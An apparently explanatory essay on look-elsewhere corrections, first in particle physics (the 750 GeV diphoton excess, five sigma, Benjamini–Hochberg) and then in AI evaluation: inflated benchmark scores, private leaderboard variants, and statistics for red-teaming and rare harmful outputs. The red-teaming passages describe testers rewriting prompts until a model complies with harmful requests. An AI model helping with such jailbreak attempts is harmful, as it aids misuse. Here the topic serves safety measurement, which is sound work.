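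In December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS experiments both reported an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV. The Standard Model has no particle at that mass, so a real signal would have been the first particle found beyond the model. In *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016), ATLAS gave a final local significance of 3.9 sigma for a particle without spin. To find the global significance, the collaboration simulated many experiments without a signal and searched each one for its most significant excess, across masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and widths from zero to 10% of the mass. This gave a global significance of 2.1 sigma.

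The 3.9 sigma was for a broad bump, 45 GeV wide, and the best narrow bump had a local significance of only 2.9 sigma. Letting the width vary to get the higher figure, but correcting only for the range of masses, would have overstated the evidence.

CMS reported a local significance of 3.4 sigma and a global significance of 1.6 sigma in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016). It used the method of Gross and Vitells but counted the low crossings in the real data instead of in simulations, then corrected for the different widths and spins it had tried. Counting in a single data set is less precise, and CMS estimated that this made the global significance uncertain by about 10%.

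Some theorists were more impressed. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance of the two experiments above 3 sigma and called it strong evidence for new physics. There was a reasonable case for taking the coincidence seriously, because once one experiment has found an excess at a particular mass, an excess at the same mass in the other needs much less correction. The second search no longer covers the whole mass range.

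Others doubted the local significance itself. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016), in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*, replaced ATLAS's smooth background curve with a more flexible one, which lowered the local significance from 3.9 to 2 sigma. They argued that the ATLAS curve ran too low near 750 GeV because its shape was determined almost entirely by the many events at low masses. The choice of curve was a researcher degree of freedom, and no trials factor corrects for it, because the simulations used to calculate the factor keep the form of the background curve fixed.

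But ATLAS had good reasons for its choice of curve. It had tested candidate curves on simulated backgrounds and chosen the simplest one that passed, and a statistical check gave no reason to use a more complicated one. A separate estimate, based mainly on theoretical calculations, predicted 6.7 background events between 720 and 780 GeV, and the curve predicted 6.8. Davis and colleagues also chose their curve after seeing the excess. Their result shows that the significance depended heavily on the choice of curve, but it doesn't show that ATLAS made a mistake.

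More data settled the question. CMS collected about four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015 and found no excess near 750 GeV, according to *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016). Its largest excess was now near 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma and a global significance below 1 sigma. ATLAS also found nothing significant in its new data, according to *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016).

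In 2015, CMS fixed its selection rules before it looked at the masses where a new particle might appear, so its analysts had not tuned those rules to create the bump. The bump was still a fluke, because blind analysis does not prevent chance fluctuations in the data.

The table compares these excesses with one that CMS reported in March 2026 in *Search for a narrow resonance*, which covers photon pairs between 10 and 70 GeV. The trials factors are approximate because most come from rounded significances.

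| Excess | Local | Global | Trials factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 126 GeV, early 2012 | 3.5 sigma | 2.2 sigma | 60 | Higgs boson |
| ATLAS, 126 GeV, July 2012 | 5.9 sigma | 5.1 sigma | 100 | Higgs boson |
| ATLAS, 750 GeV | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma | 370 | Vanished |
| CMS, 750 GeV | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma | 160 | Vanished |
| CMS, 13.6 GeV | 3.5 sigma | 1.9 sigma | 120 | Unconfirmed |

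In early 2012 the evidence for the Higgs boson was about as strong, after correction, as the evidence ATLAS later had for a particle at 750 GeV. Physicists could not have used the global significance to tell which was real. They had other reasons to favour the Higgs boson, because a well-tested theory required something like it and nothing required a particle at 750 GeV, but they needed new data to be sure in both cases.

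### How far "elsewhere" extends

To calculate a global p-value, physicists have to decide which places count as "elsewhere." The more places they count, the less surprising the same bump becomes. Grosso and colleagues distinguish three scopes: a single plot, a set of analyses, and everything a laboratory does. A graduate student with one analysis would probably count the masses in one plot. The coordinator of a research programme might count every analysis in it, and the head of the laboratory could count every analysis at every experiment.

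Physicists can disagree about how many places they searched, even in a single plot. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, experiments at an earlier collider had excluded a Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. Leaving those masses out of the search range makes the trials factor smaller. Grosso and colleagues would include them, because most physicists would still have claimed a discovery if a strong signal had turned up there. A good general rule seems to be that researchers should count any part of the data where they would have reported a striking result, whether or not they expected to find one.

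When physicists run several analyses, the correction depends on how the analyses are related. Suppose a new particle can decay in six ways. If a theory predicts how often each decay happens, physicists can combine all six into a single test and don't need to correct for their number. If the rates are unknown and they test each decay separately, they have six chances of finding a fluke. In a simulated example, Grosso and colleagues found that scanning over possible masses contributed much more to the correction than the number of decays. For the decay with the sharpest bump, the scan alone had a trials factor of about 100.

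Some searches include many analyses, and the correction has to account for all of them. Physicists on CDF, an experiment at Fermilab, sorted collisions into 399 types by the particles they produced and checked 5,036 plots of mass for anything unexpected. To get a global p-value for such a search, physicists simulate the entire experiment without a signal, run the same search on every plot, and record the most significant bump in any of them. This works for any number of plots, but each one adds computing time.

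Nobody formally corrects for everything a laboratory does. ATLAS found a 2.1 sigma result at 750 GeV, and the probability of a result at least that strong arising by chance is about 1.8%. If a laboratory runs 100 independent searches and there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one such result is more than 80%, and the laboratory should expect one or two.

By convention, physicists correct for the range covered by their own analysis, which others can at least reproduce. Grosso and colleagues consider a global p-value incomplete unless the paper also states what its authors counted as "elsewhere". A more sceptical reader can then add a further correction. The three scopes also leave out repeated looks as data accumulate, which give a fluke more chances to appear over time.

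Physicists don't make this correction when they rule out a particle, because testing more masses doesn't make them more likely to exclude a real one. Suppose they test 1,000 possible masses and exclude each at 95% confidence, accepting a 5% risk of error each time. If the particle exists, it has only one mass, so only one of those tests can wrongly exclude it, and the risk stays at 5%. If several of the effects they are testing for could exist together, the chance of wrongly excluding at least one does grow with the number of tests.

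### Five sigma as a correction for a whole field

The usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics began as a rough correction for all the searching done across the field. Physicists in the 1960s were inspecting huge numbers of plots by eye. Rosenfeld's 1968 survey of doubtful particles, which also described the GAME program, estimated that this created 100,000 or more chances a year for a fluke to appear as a bump.

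At that rate, chance alone would produce about 135 bumps of 3 sigma or more every year, and about three of 4 sigma or more. These were enough to explain many of the new particles that other experiments had failed to confirm. A 5-sigma bump would appear by chance only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma, and told experimenters that anything less was only a reason to repeat the experiment.

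The figure of 100,000 was a guess, and the field has changed since, but the threshold barely depends on it. If physicists produced ten times as many potential bumps, they would need about 5.4 sigma to keep false discoveries equally rare. The threshold rises so little because, at this level, the probability of a fluke falls steeply with each added fraction of a sigma.

In 1968 physicists could not calculate a trials factor for an individual search, so their only protection was a high threshold for the local significance. They can calculate one now, but they still usually apply the threshold to the local significance, which treats very different searches alike. A local excess of 5 sigma has a global significance of almost 5 sigma if the physicists knew where to look, but possibly only 3 or 4 after a wide scan. Grosso and colleagues would apply the threshold to the global significance instead.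 Physicists would then correct for their own search explicitly, and the high threshold would only have to allow for everyone else's searches.

The five-sigma threshold also has to allow for errors in the analysis, but it protects against them much less reliably. A wrong background curve can produce an excess of any size, and collecting more data with the same wrong curve will make the excess more significant.

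### Any false claim, or a small share of them

All of these corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false claim in a set of tests. This makes sense when a single false claim would do a lot of damage. For example, if physicists announce a new particle, thousands of people may change what they work on.

Other researchers can tolerate some mistakes. A geneticist who tests millions of genetic variants for a link to a disease expects to find many real links and will retest the best candidates anyway. A list of 20 candidates with one false lead is a good result for her, but it counts as a failure under the family-wise error rate, and a rule strict enough to prevent it would miss many real links. Geneticists therefore often control the false discovery rate, the average share of claims that are false.

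The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Researchers choose an acceptable rate $\alpha$, such as 5%, and sort their $N$ p-values from smallest to largest. Then they find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha$$

and claim an effect for the $k$ smallest p-values. The smallest has to pass the same threshold as under Bonferroni if it is the only claim, but the threshold rises for each additional one. A long list of small p-values is itself evidence that many of the effects are real, so the procedure can afford to be more generous.

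Grosso and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated search of 50 classes of particle collision. They put a signal in 10 of the classes, with expected local significances between 2.5 and 4.5 sigma, and only background in the other 40. Within each class they corrected for the scan over masses in the way Gross and Vitells recommend, so the comparison covers only the correction for the number of classes.

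In one run, 11 classes had a p-value below 5%, and three of these contained only background. Bonferroni required a p-value below 0.001 and selected five classes, all with real signals. Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same five and one more, which also had a real signal. Its p-value of 0.0035 was below the sixth threshold of 0.006. The next class had a real signal too, but it was not selected because its p-value of 0.0079 was slightly above the seventh threshold of 0.007.

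Over 3,000 runs, the averages were as follows.

| Method | Chance of any false claim | Share of claims that are false | Real signals found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% | 20% | 7.0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22% | 4% | 4.9 |
| Bonferroni | 4% | 1% | 3.4 |

The Šidák correction gave almost the same results as Bonferroni. Both missed about two thirds of the real signals. Benjamini–Hochberg found over 40% more real signals, but it also produced at least one false positive in about one run out of five.

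Benjamini–Hochberg's advantage over Bonferroni depends on how many real signals there are, and the simulation had plenty. If there were none, every claim would be false, so controlling the share of false claims would be the same as controlling the chance of making any, and Benjamini–Hochberg would be about as strict as Bonferroni. The simulation also treated the classes as independent. The procedure still works if the tests tend to err in the same direction, but if researchers don't know how the tests are related, they need a stricter version, which divides every threshold by about 4.5 when there are 50 tests.

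The 5% is also an average over the whole list. The claims with the smallest p-values are usually much less likely to be false than the ones that barely passed, so one of the weakest claims may have more than a 5% chance of being false. Researchers could even help a doubtful claim pass by adding tests of effects already known to be real, because each of these raises the p-value threshold for the rest.

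Grosso and colleagues therefore recommend Benjamini–Hochberg for screening, where a false lead wastes only the effort of checking it, and control of the family-wise error rate for announcing a discovery. The follow-up has to use new data, because a class that passed the screening partly by luck will still look impressive in the data used to screen it. For example, the bump at 750 GeV remained in the 2015 data after the 2016 data had shown nothing there.

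## Counting the attempts behind an AI score

Readers of a physics paper can see the range of masses that physicists scanned and estimate how many chances a fluke had to appear. An AI developer's results table shows only the model the developer released and the tests it chose to report. Every other combination of model and test that could have supplied the headline score also counts as "elsewhere", and readers never see most of them.

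| What can vary | How it adds attempts | What a reader can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model variants | Training several versions and releasing the top scorer | The released version |
| Checkpoints | Testing copies of the model saved during training | Almost nothing |
| Prompts | Rewording the instructions until the score rises | The final prompt, if the developer publishes it |
| Scaffolds | Trying other tools, step limits or numbers of retries | A name or short description |
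| Random seeds | Repeating the training or the test with new random numbers | Sometimes the number of runs |
| Subsets | Dropping "faulty" questions or reporting one category | The number of questions |
| Metrics | Counting success on the first try, or on any of several | The metric reported |
| Benchmarks | Running 30 tests and reporting ten | The ten |

A developer choosing among five checkpoints, four prompts, three scaffolds and two metrics has 120 possible scores for one benchmark. Readers can sometimes find signs of discarded attempts, for example when a developer drops a benchmark it reported for its previous model, or reports results on only 477 of a test's 500 questions. They usually can't tell how many variants, checkpoints and seeds the developer tried and discarded.

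Even changing only the seed can change a model's score. Fleuret, in *Proper evaluation protocols*, trained the same network 100 times to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random numbers it started from. The error rate ranged from 0.82% to 1.3%, with a median of 1.0%. Reporting only the best run would make the error rate look almost a fifth lower than the median, even though nothing had been improved.

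Developers are right to try many things, but they create a problem when they report the same score they used to pick the winner. If they instead use separate questions to choose among the 120 combinations, then run the winner once on the real test, its score needs no correction.

### The best of twenty

Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good variants, each with a true rate of 70%, and tests them on 500 questions. The standard error of one score is again 2.05 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 3.8 points, above the true rate. If the developer reports that score, it will be about 73.8% for a model whose true rate is 70%.

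Inflation grows fastest over the first few attempts. Trying five variants inflates the best score by 2.4 points, and trying a hundred inflates it by only 5.1. An ordinary error bar doesn't show this inflation because it is calculated as if the model had not been selected for its score. In about 40% of such searches, the winner's 95% interval would lie entirely above 70%.

Variants of one model rarely have independent errors, however. They tend to miss the same questions, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers all 20 scores together and helps none of them to win. Only the differences between variants can produce a lucky winner. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two variants' results on the same question, the inflation for 20 variants is approximately

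$$1.87 \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Evaluators can estimate $\rho$ from the share of questions on which one variant is right and the other wrong. Call that share $d$. For two variants with the same true rate $p$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

The effective number of attempts is the number of independent variants that would give the same inflation.

| Questions on which two variants differ | Correlation $\rho$ | Inflation (points) | Effective attempts |
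|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 21% | 0.5 | 2.7 | 6 to 7 |
| 8.4% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Trying twenty near-copies of a model can inflate the best score less than trying five very different models, because near-copies add few new chances for a fluke. The same is true in physics when a search scans the same range of masses in finer steps. If a developer reports only "we tried 20 variants", readers still need to know how much the variants differed.

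Each entry on a public leaderboard counts as an attempt. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from real software projects. The researchers' snapshot of its leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries on those tasks, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down because scores on the full test are less noisy, as it has more tasks.

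The answer was 0.9 points. This is far below 3.8 because most of the 173 entries were too weak to win by luck, and the strong ones solve many of the same tasks. Still, seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of luck, since each new record had to beat an old one that was also inflated.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The method can overcorrect when one model is far ahead. It also counts only leaderboard entries, so if a company tested ten versions in private and submitted the best, the method counts one attempt.

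### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that shows users two anonymous replies to their prompt and asks which is better. Its operators turn the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 10 points wins about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 public models from 42 providers. It found that some providers had tested several unreleased variants under code names and could then publish only the best. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

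To count the variants, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, along with ten to Google and seven to Amazon. A separate leaderboard for images had 16 more from Meta. A model's answer is imperfect evidence of who trained it, since some of Arena's own experimental systems named Google or OpenAI. But nearly all the variants attributed to Meta named Llama or Meta, often dozens of times.

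Singh and colleagues then simulated the benefit of choosing among variants of differing quality. The paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and appendix.

They also tried it on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

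LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It said the 17-point gap between the identical models was ordinary noise because their error bars overlapped. That is true, but a provider who can withhold the lower score can still benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher one. LMArena also estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this benefit would fade as new votes came in.

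The two sides disagree less about how much luck can inflate a score than these figures suggest. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues calculate that picking the best of 50 identical variants would inflate the score by 17.7 points, but their approximation overestimates the effect. The expected maximum of 50 normal draws with that standard error is about 14 points above the mean, not far from the operators' figure of 11.

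Their actual disagreement is about variants that differ in quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation confuses luck with real differences, and that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good objection. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The top scorer of 50 variants will then appear about 47 points better than the average variant, but only about 4 of those points come from luck. The other 43 reflect voters' real preference for that variant.

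The score of the chosen variant would then be nearly right, but the ranking of companies could still be unfair. A company that submits one model has no chance to find its best variant, so it could rank below a rival whose models are weaker on average. A variant that voters prefer may also be no better at anything else. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. They promised to add the publicly available version.

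LMArena (2025) changed its policy that May. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Under the broader rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of any model that providers tested anonymously is preliminary until it has "enough" new votes, with no number given. For models listed at an early release, the provider must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules.

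New votes are the right way to correct for luck, because nobody used them to choose the model. But Arena doesn't say whether the score still includes votes from before the release. If it does, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave three fifths of the inflation. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a cap on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. Arena has adopted neither, and it still shares private test results only with the provider, so readers cannot count the attempts.

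### Shuffling the whole results table

With complete records, evaluators could calculate a global p-value for an AI result much as physicists do for a bump. Suppose a developer reports that its new model, the best of 20 variants, beat the old one by 74% to 70% on 500 questions, and that any two of these 21 models differ on 21% of the questions. If the developer had chosen a single variant in advance, a 4-point lead would have a one-sided p-value of about 2.6%. But if all 21 models are equally good, at least one of the 20 variants will lead the old model by that much about 21% of the time. The trials factor is therefore about 8, whereas it would be 20 under a Bonferroni correction.

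That calculation relies on a known disagreement rate and a normal distribution. A permutation test needs neither:

1. For each question, shuffle the 21 models' grades among the 21 names at random.
2. Rerun the developer's whole selection on the shuffled table. Score every variant, pick the best by the same rule, and record its lead over the old model.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles in which the winning lead was at least as large as the real one. That share is the global p-value.

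Shuffling grades between models within each question keeps the hard questions hard, so the test automatically accounts for models missing the same questions. If the developer also chose among metrics, a model's grades on a question under all the metrics must be shuffled as a unit. If the developer chose among benchmarks, evaluators should express each lead in standard errors, or the smallest and noisiest benchmark will produce the largest lead in too many of the shuffles.

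Statisticians have used this approach since the 1990s. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), which describes software for it, calls it max correction because the test keeps only the largest result from each shuffle. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses it to compare a model before and after a change, taking the largest standardised drop on any task.

If questions come in related groups, evaluators have to shuffle whole groups. The tasks in *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents set up software, fall into 14 families. Swapping or keeping two models' names in each family gives $2^{14}$, or 16,384, possible arrangements, few enough to try them all. When *FDE-Bench* compared Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, only 24 arrangements gave a gap as large as the real one, a p-value of 0.0015. When it compared Gemini 3.6 Flash with Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 arrangements did, a p-value of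 0.59. These are local p-values for single pairs, but applying the same swaps to every model at once could correct for a search through the whole table.

Shuffled tables can also expose a faulty statistical method, since any difference it finds in them is false. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports this check on four benchmarks, with 200 shuffles each. The method wrongly found at least one difference in 5% to 7% of the shuffles, close to its 5% target.

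The calculation would require the developer to keep every variant's grades on every question, including those of the variants it discarded, and to label each grade with its checkpoint, prompt, scaffold, seed and scoring rule. The developer would also have to record how it picked the winner in enough detail for a program to repeat the choice. Twenty variants on ten benchmarks of 500 questions make 100,000 grades, a small file that an auditor could check without seeing the models or their answers.

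If a developer has kept only a count of its attempts, readers can fall back on a Bonferroni correction. If it has no count, they can estimate how many attempts would be enough to explain the result by chance. A local p-value of 0.001 stays at or below 5% after Bonferroni for up to 50 attempts, so a reader who thinks the developer probably tried hundreds should not be convinced.

A small global p-value shows only that the models are not all equally good. The winner's lead is still inflated. A shuffle can't reproduce choices that somebody made by intuition or variants they designed after seeing earlier scores, and it doesn't show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again with a new seed.

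Testing on new questions avoids most of this work. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers stop searching, freeze a shortlist of prompts or programs, and collect new questions. They then repeatedly split these questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In the paper's main experiments, a candidate that scores 10 percentage points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the final score is close to the shortlist's average. A developer who intends to release only the best candidate would want stronger weights, or could test that candidate once on all the new questions.

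### Error bars for more than two models

For tables with many models, current guidance builds on Miller's advice to compare models question by question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends separating each model's effect from each question's difficulty. Evaluators first run a single test of whether any of the models differ. If any do, evaluators can find out which ones with Tukey's test, a standard correction for comparing every pair.

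*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends widening the error bars with the Šidák correction for tests with fewer than 100 items. In its comparison, resampling methods that account for the similarity between models had no advantage at that size, and came closer to their target only at around 200 items.

Five models form ten pairs, and to be 95% confident in all ten intervals at once, evaluators must extend each one 2.80 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. If two models disagree on 21% of 500 questions, the margin grows from 4.0 points to 5.7. But a developer could apply this correction to the five models in its table and never mention the 19 variants it left out.

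### When one hit is enough

When evaluators are looking for failures instead of high scores, they should not discount a finding because it took many attempts. If a tester tries 10,000 prompts and one of them gets a model to write working instructions for a weapon, the model has failed. High scores need the discount because they are estimates, and picking the highest favours estimates with lucky errors. A harmful reply doesn't need it, because other people can read the reply and check whether it is harmful.

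If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts. A person should check the flagged replies by reading them and running the prompt again.

In both situations, the chance of at least one hit rises with the number of attempts, as in the Šidák correction. A large number of attempts is a reason to doubt the finding when the hits are flukes, but a reason to worry about what will happen once millions of people use the model when the hits are real failures.

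The number of attempts then indicates how rare the failure is or how hard it is to produce. Suppose the tester drew the 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and one failed. The best estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, with an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. At a million requests a day, that is from 2 or 3 failures a day to about 560. Even if no prompts had failed, the rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day.

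If the tester instead kept rewriting the prompt until the model complied, the 10,000 attempts are weak evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users. They show roughly how much work an attacker would need to do, and the tester should report the time and money spent as well as the number of attempts.

Selection can still distort a failure's estimated rate. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a true success rate of 5%, and the tester tries each one ten times. About a dozen will work at least three times by chance. The harmful replies are real, but it would be wrong to report that those prompts succeed at least 30% of the time. The tester should sample those prompts again and estimate their success rates from only the new results.

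### Estimating failures too rare to see

Developers test models on thousands of prompts and then release them to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the smaller set of prompts to predict how a model will behave on the larger one. For each prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model will produce a given harmful behaviour. Even a prompt that the model almost always refuses may have a small probability of producing that behaviour.

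They then look at how the highest probability grows as they test more prompts. They convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and use a result from the statistics of extremes, which implies that the highest score should often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts makes the model fail once in a million tries ($10^{-6}$), and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). If the straight line holds, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts should cause failures at a rate of about $10^{-2.7}$, and the worst of 100,000 at about $10^{-1.8}$, or once in 60 tries. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures.

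Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, which suggests that some of the remaining forecasts were off by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

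For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes much less work than generating and grading thousands of replies, but it is only a rough guide to whether a reply would help anyone. They also assume that prompts after release resemble those in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal will break that assumption, and the real risk could then be much higher than the forecast.

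*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses the statistics of extremes to forecast the worst prompt a model will receive. It took 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, used 30% of the resulting prompts for estimation, and used the other 70% to represent prompts after release.

Both forecasts depend on good estimates of tiny probabilities, and sampling replies at random is a slow way to get them. If a prompt fails once in a million tries, a tester would need about 100 million replies to see 100 failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its replies and spend more computing on those that its internal activity suggests are heading toward a failure. They weight each continuation so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimated failure rate.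 In their safety tests, this gave more reliable estimates than random sampling for the same effort.

Developers choosing among such methods also have to decide which mistakes are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high wastes safety staff's time. It proposes a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for each kind of error. Developers should set these penalties before they see the methods' estimates.

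## Fixing the protocol and the threshold before the data

Particle physicists have settled in advance how much evidence each kind of claim needs. They conventionally require five sigma to claim a discovery, but only 95% confidence, or about 1.6 sigma, to exclude an effect of a stated size or larger. With these thresholds, they will wrongly exclude a real particle up to one time in 20, but mistake a fluctuation at a given place in the data for a discovery only about one time in 3.5 million.

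Grosso and colleagues explain the difference by the consequences of each mistake. After a false discovery, theorists and experimenters reorganise their work around a particle that isn't there. After a false exclusion, another experiment, or the same one with more data, will find the particle later. The high threshold for discoveries also takes into account all the searches done across the field, as Rosenfeld argued in 1968.

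### How physicists rule something out

To exclude a particle, physicists instead assume that it exists and calculate how often they would then see so few events. If the particle would produce $s$ events on average and nothing else could produce any, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-s}$. This falls to about 5% when $s$ is 3, so a search that finds nothing excludes any particle that should have produced at least three events on average.

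Background events complicate this. If physicists expect $b$ of them, the probability of seeing nothing at all is $e^{-(s+b)}$. With $b = 3$, that is already 5% when $s$ is zero, so an empty run would seem to exclude even the rarest particle. Nearly all collider physicists prevent this with the CLs method, which divides by the probability that background alone would look this empty:

$$\frac{e^{-(s+b)}}{e^{-b}} = e^{-s}$$

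The limit is then three events again, however quiet the run.

Physicists need no trials factor for these exclusions, since a particle has only one mass. Grosso and colleagues cite a general proof by the statistician Richard Lockhart that the factor cannot exceed the number of tested hypotheses that can be true at once. An exclusion tests the hypothesis "the particle has this mass", which can be true of at most one mass. A discovery search tests the hypothesis "there is nothing at this mass", which can be true of every mass, so the factor can be large.

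Grosso and colleagues also propose new thresholds, which they call "starting points, not settled standards". All three apply to the global significance.

| Claim | Proposed global threshold | Chance of a fluctuation this large |
|---|---|---|
| A new effect beyond the Standard Model | 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million |
| An effect the Standard Model predicts | 3.5 sigma | 1 in 4,300 |
| An anomaly worth following up | 3 sigma | 1 in 740 |

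The threshold for new effects would be stricter than the current one. CMS had a trials factor of about 12 when it found the Higgs boson, so it would have needed a local significance of about 5.5 sigma instead of 5. The threshold for predicted effects, such as the production of Higgs bosons in pairs, is lower because physicists already have good reason to expect them and usually know where to look.

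The lowest threshold is for broad searches that flag anything unusual. Physicists would publicly report a three-sigma anomaly without claiming a discovery. They would then work out what kind of particle could have caused it, search for that particle in fresh data, and apply the five-sigma threshold to the new result.

### When missing something is the worse mistake

Evaluators who test an AI model for a dangerous capability are in the opposite position, because missing a real capability can do more harm than a false alarm. If they wrongly report that the model can help someone build a biological weapon, the developer delays the release or adds unnecessary safeguards. If they wrongly report that it can't, the developer may release it to millions of people, one of whom may discover the capability and want to use it.

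If evaluators borrowed the five-sigma rule, they would call a model safe unless the evidence of danger was overwhelming. Developers would then benefit from weak tests, because a small or careless test almost never reaches five sigma. Evaluators should instead assume that a dangerous capability exists at a level that matters and require evidence against it, as physicists do when they try to exclude a signal.

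The strength of evidence they need depends on the costs. Suppose a missed capability would cost $C_m$ and a needless delay $C_d$. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost only if the probability $\pi$ that it has the capability satisfies

$$\pi < \frac{C_d}{C_d + C_m}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a delay, $\pi$, the probability that the model has the capability, has to be below 1%. When a test has a 5% chance of missing the capability and no false alarms, a negative result lowers a 10% probability to about 0.6%, which is below that limit, but lowers a 50% probability only to about 5%. So 95% confidence may be enough when a capability is unlikely to begin with, but not when earlier models have come close to having it.

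Evaluators can still screen first and confirm later, but they need a much lower threshold for the screening. Suppose a quick test of a model with a dangerous capability gives a result of 2.5 sigma on average. A 3 sigma threshold would miss the capability 69% of the time. A 1 sigma threshold would miss it only 7% of the time, though it would also flag 16% of harmless models for a more expensive test. Misses are a bigger concern than in physics because a developer may treat a clean screening result as permission to release the model, whereas a physical signal that escapes the screening is still there to be found the next year.

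### No failures in 1,000 trials

The simplest exclusion in AI comes from a test that finds no failures. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Evaluators can exclude any $p$ for which this chance is at most $\alpha$, the error rate they accept. The upper limit is therefore

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 trials and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is 0.30%. This matches the physicists' limit of three events, since 3 divided by 1,000 is 0.3%. At a five-sigma standard, where $\alpha$ is about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, the same clean result gives a weaker limit of 1.5%.

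| Failures in 1,000 trials | Upper limit at 95% | Upper limit at five sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 2.3% |

Evaluators would need about 5,000 clean trials to get a limit of 0.3% at five sigma. That is often feasible when a program runs the trials, but the extra confidence would be mostly unjustified. Nobody can be sure to within one part in 3.5 million that the trials were independent, that the grader worked, or that a better prompt would not have brought out the capability.

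Lack of independence alone can raise the limit by a factor of ten. If the 1,000 trials are 100 prompts with ten attempts each, and a given prompt either always works or never does, the evaluators have in effect run 100 trials, and the limit is 3%. The limit also rises if the grader misses failures. If the grader catches 80% of planted failures, the limit of 0.30% becomes 0.37%.

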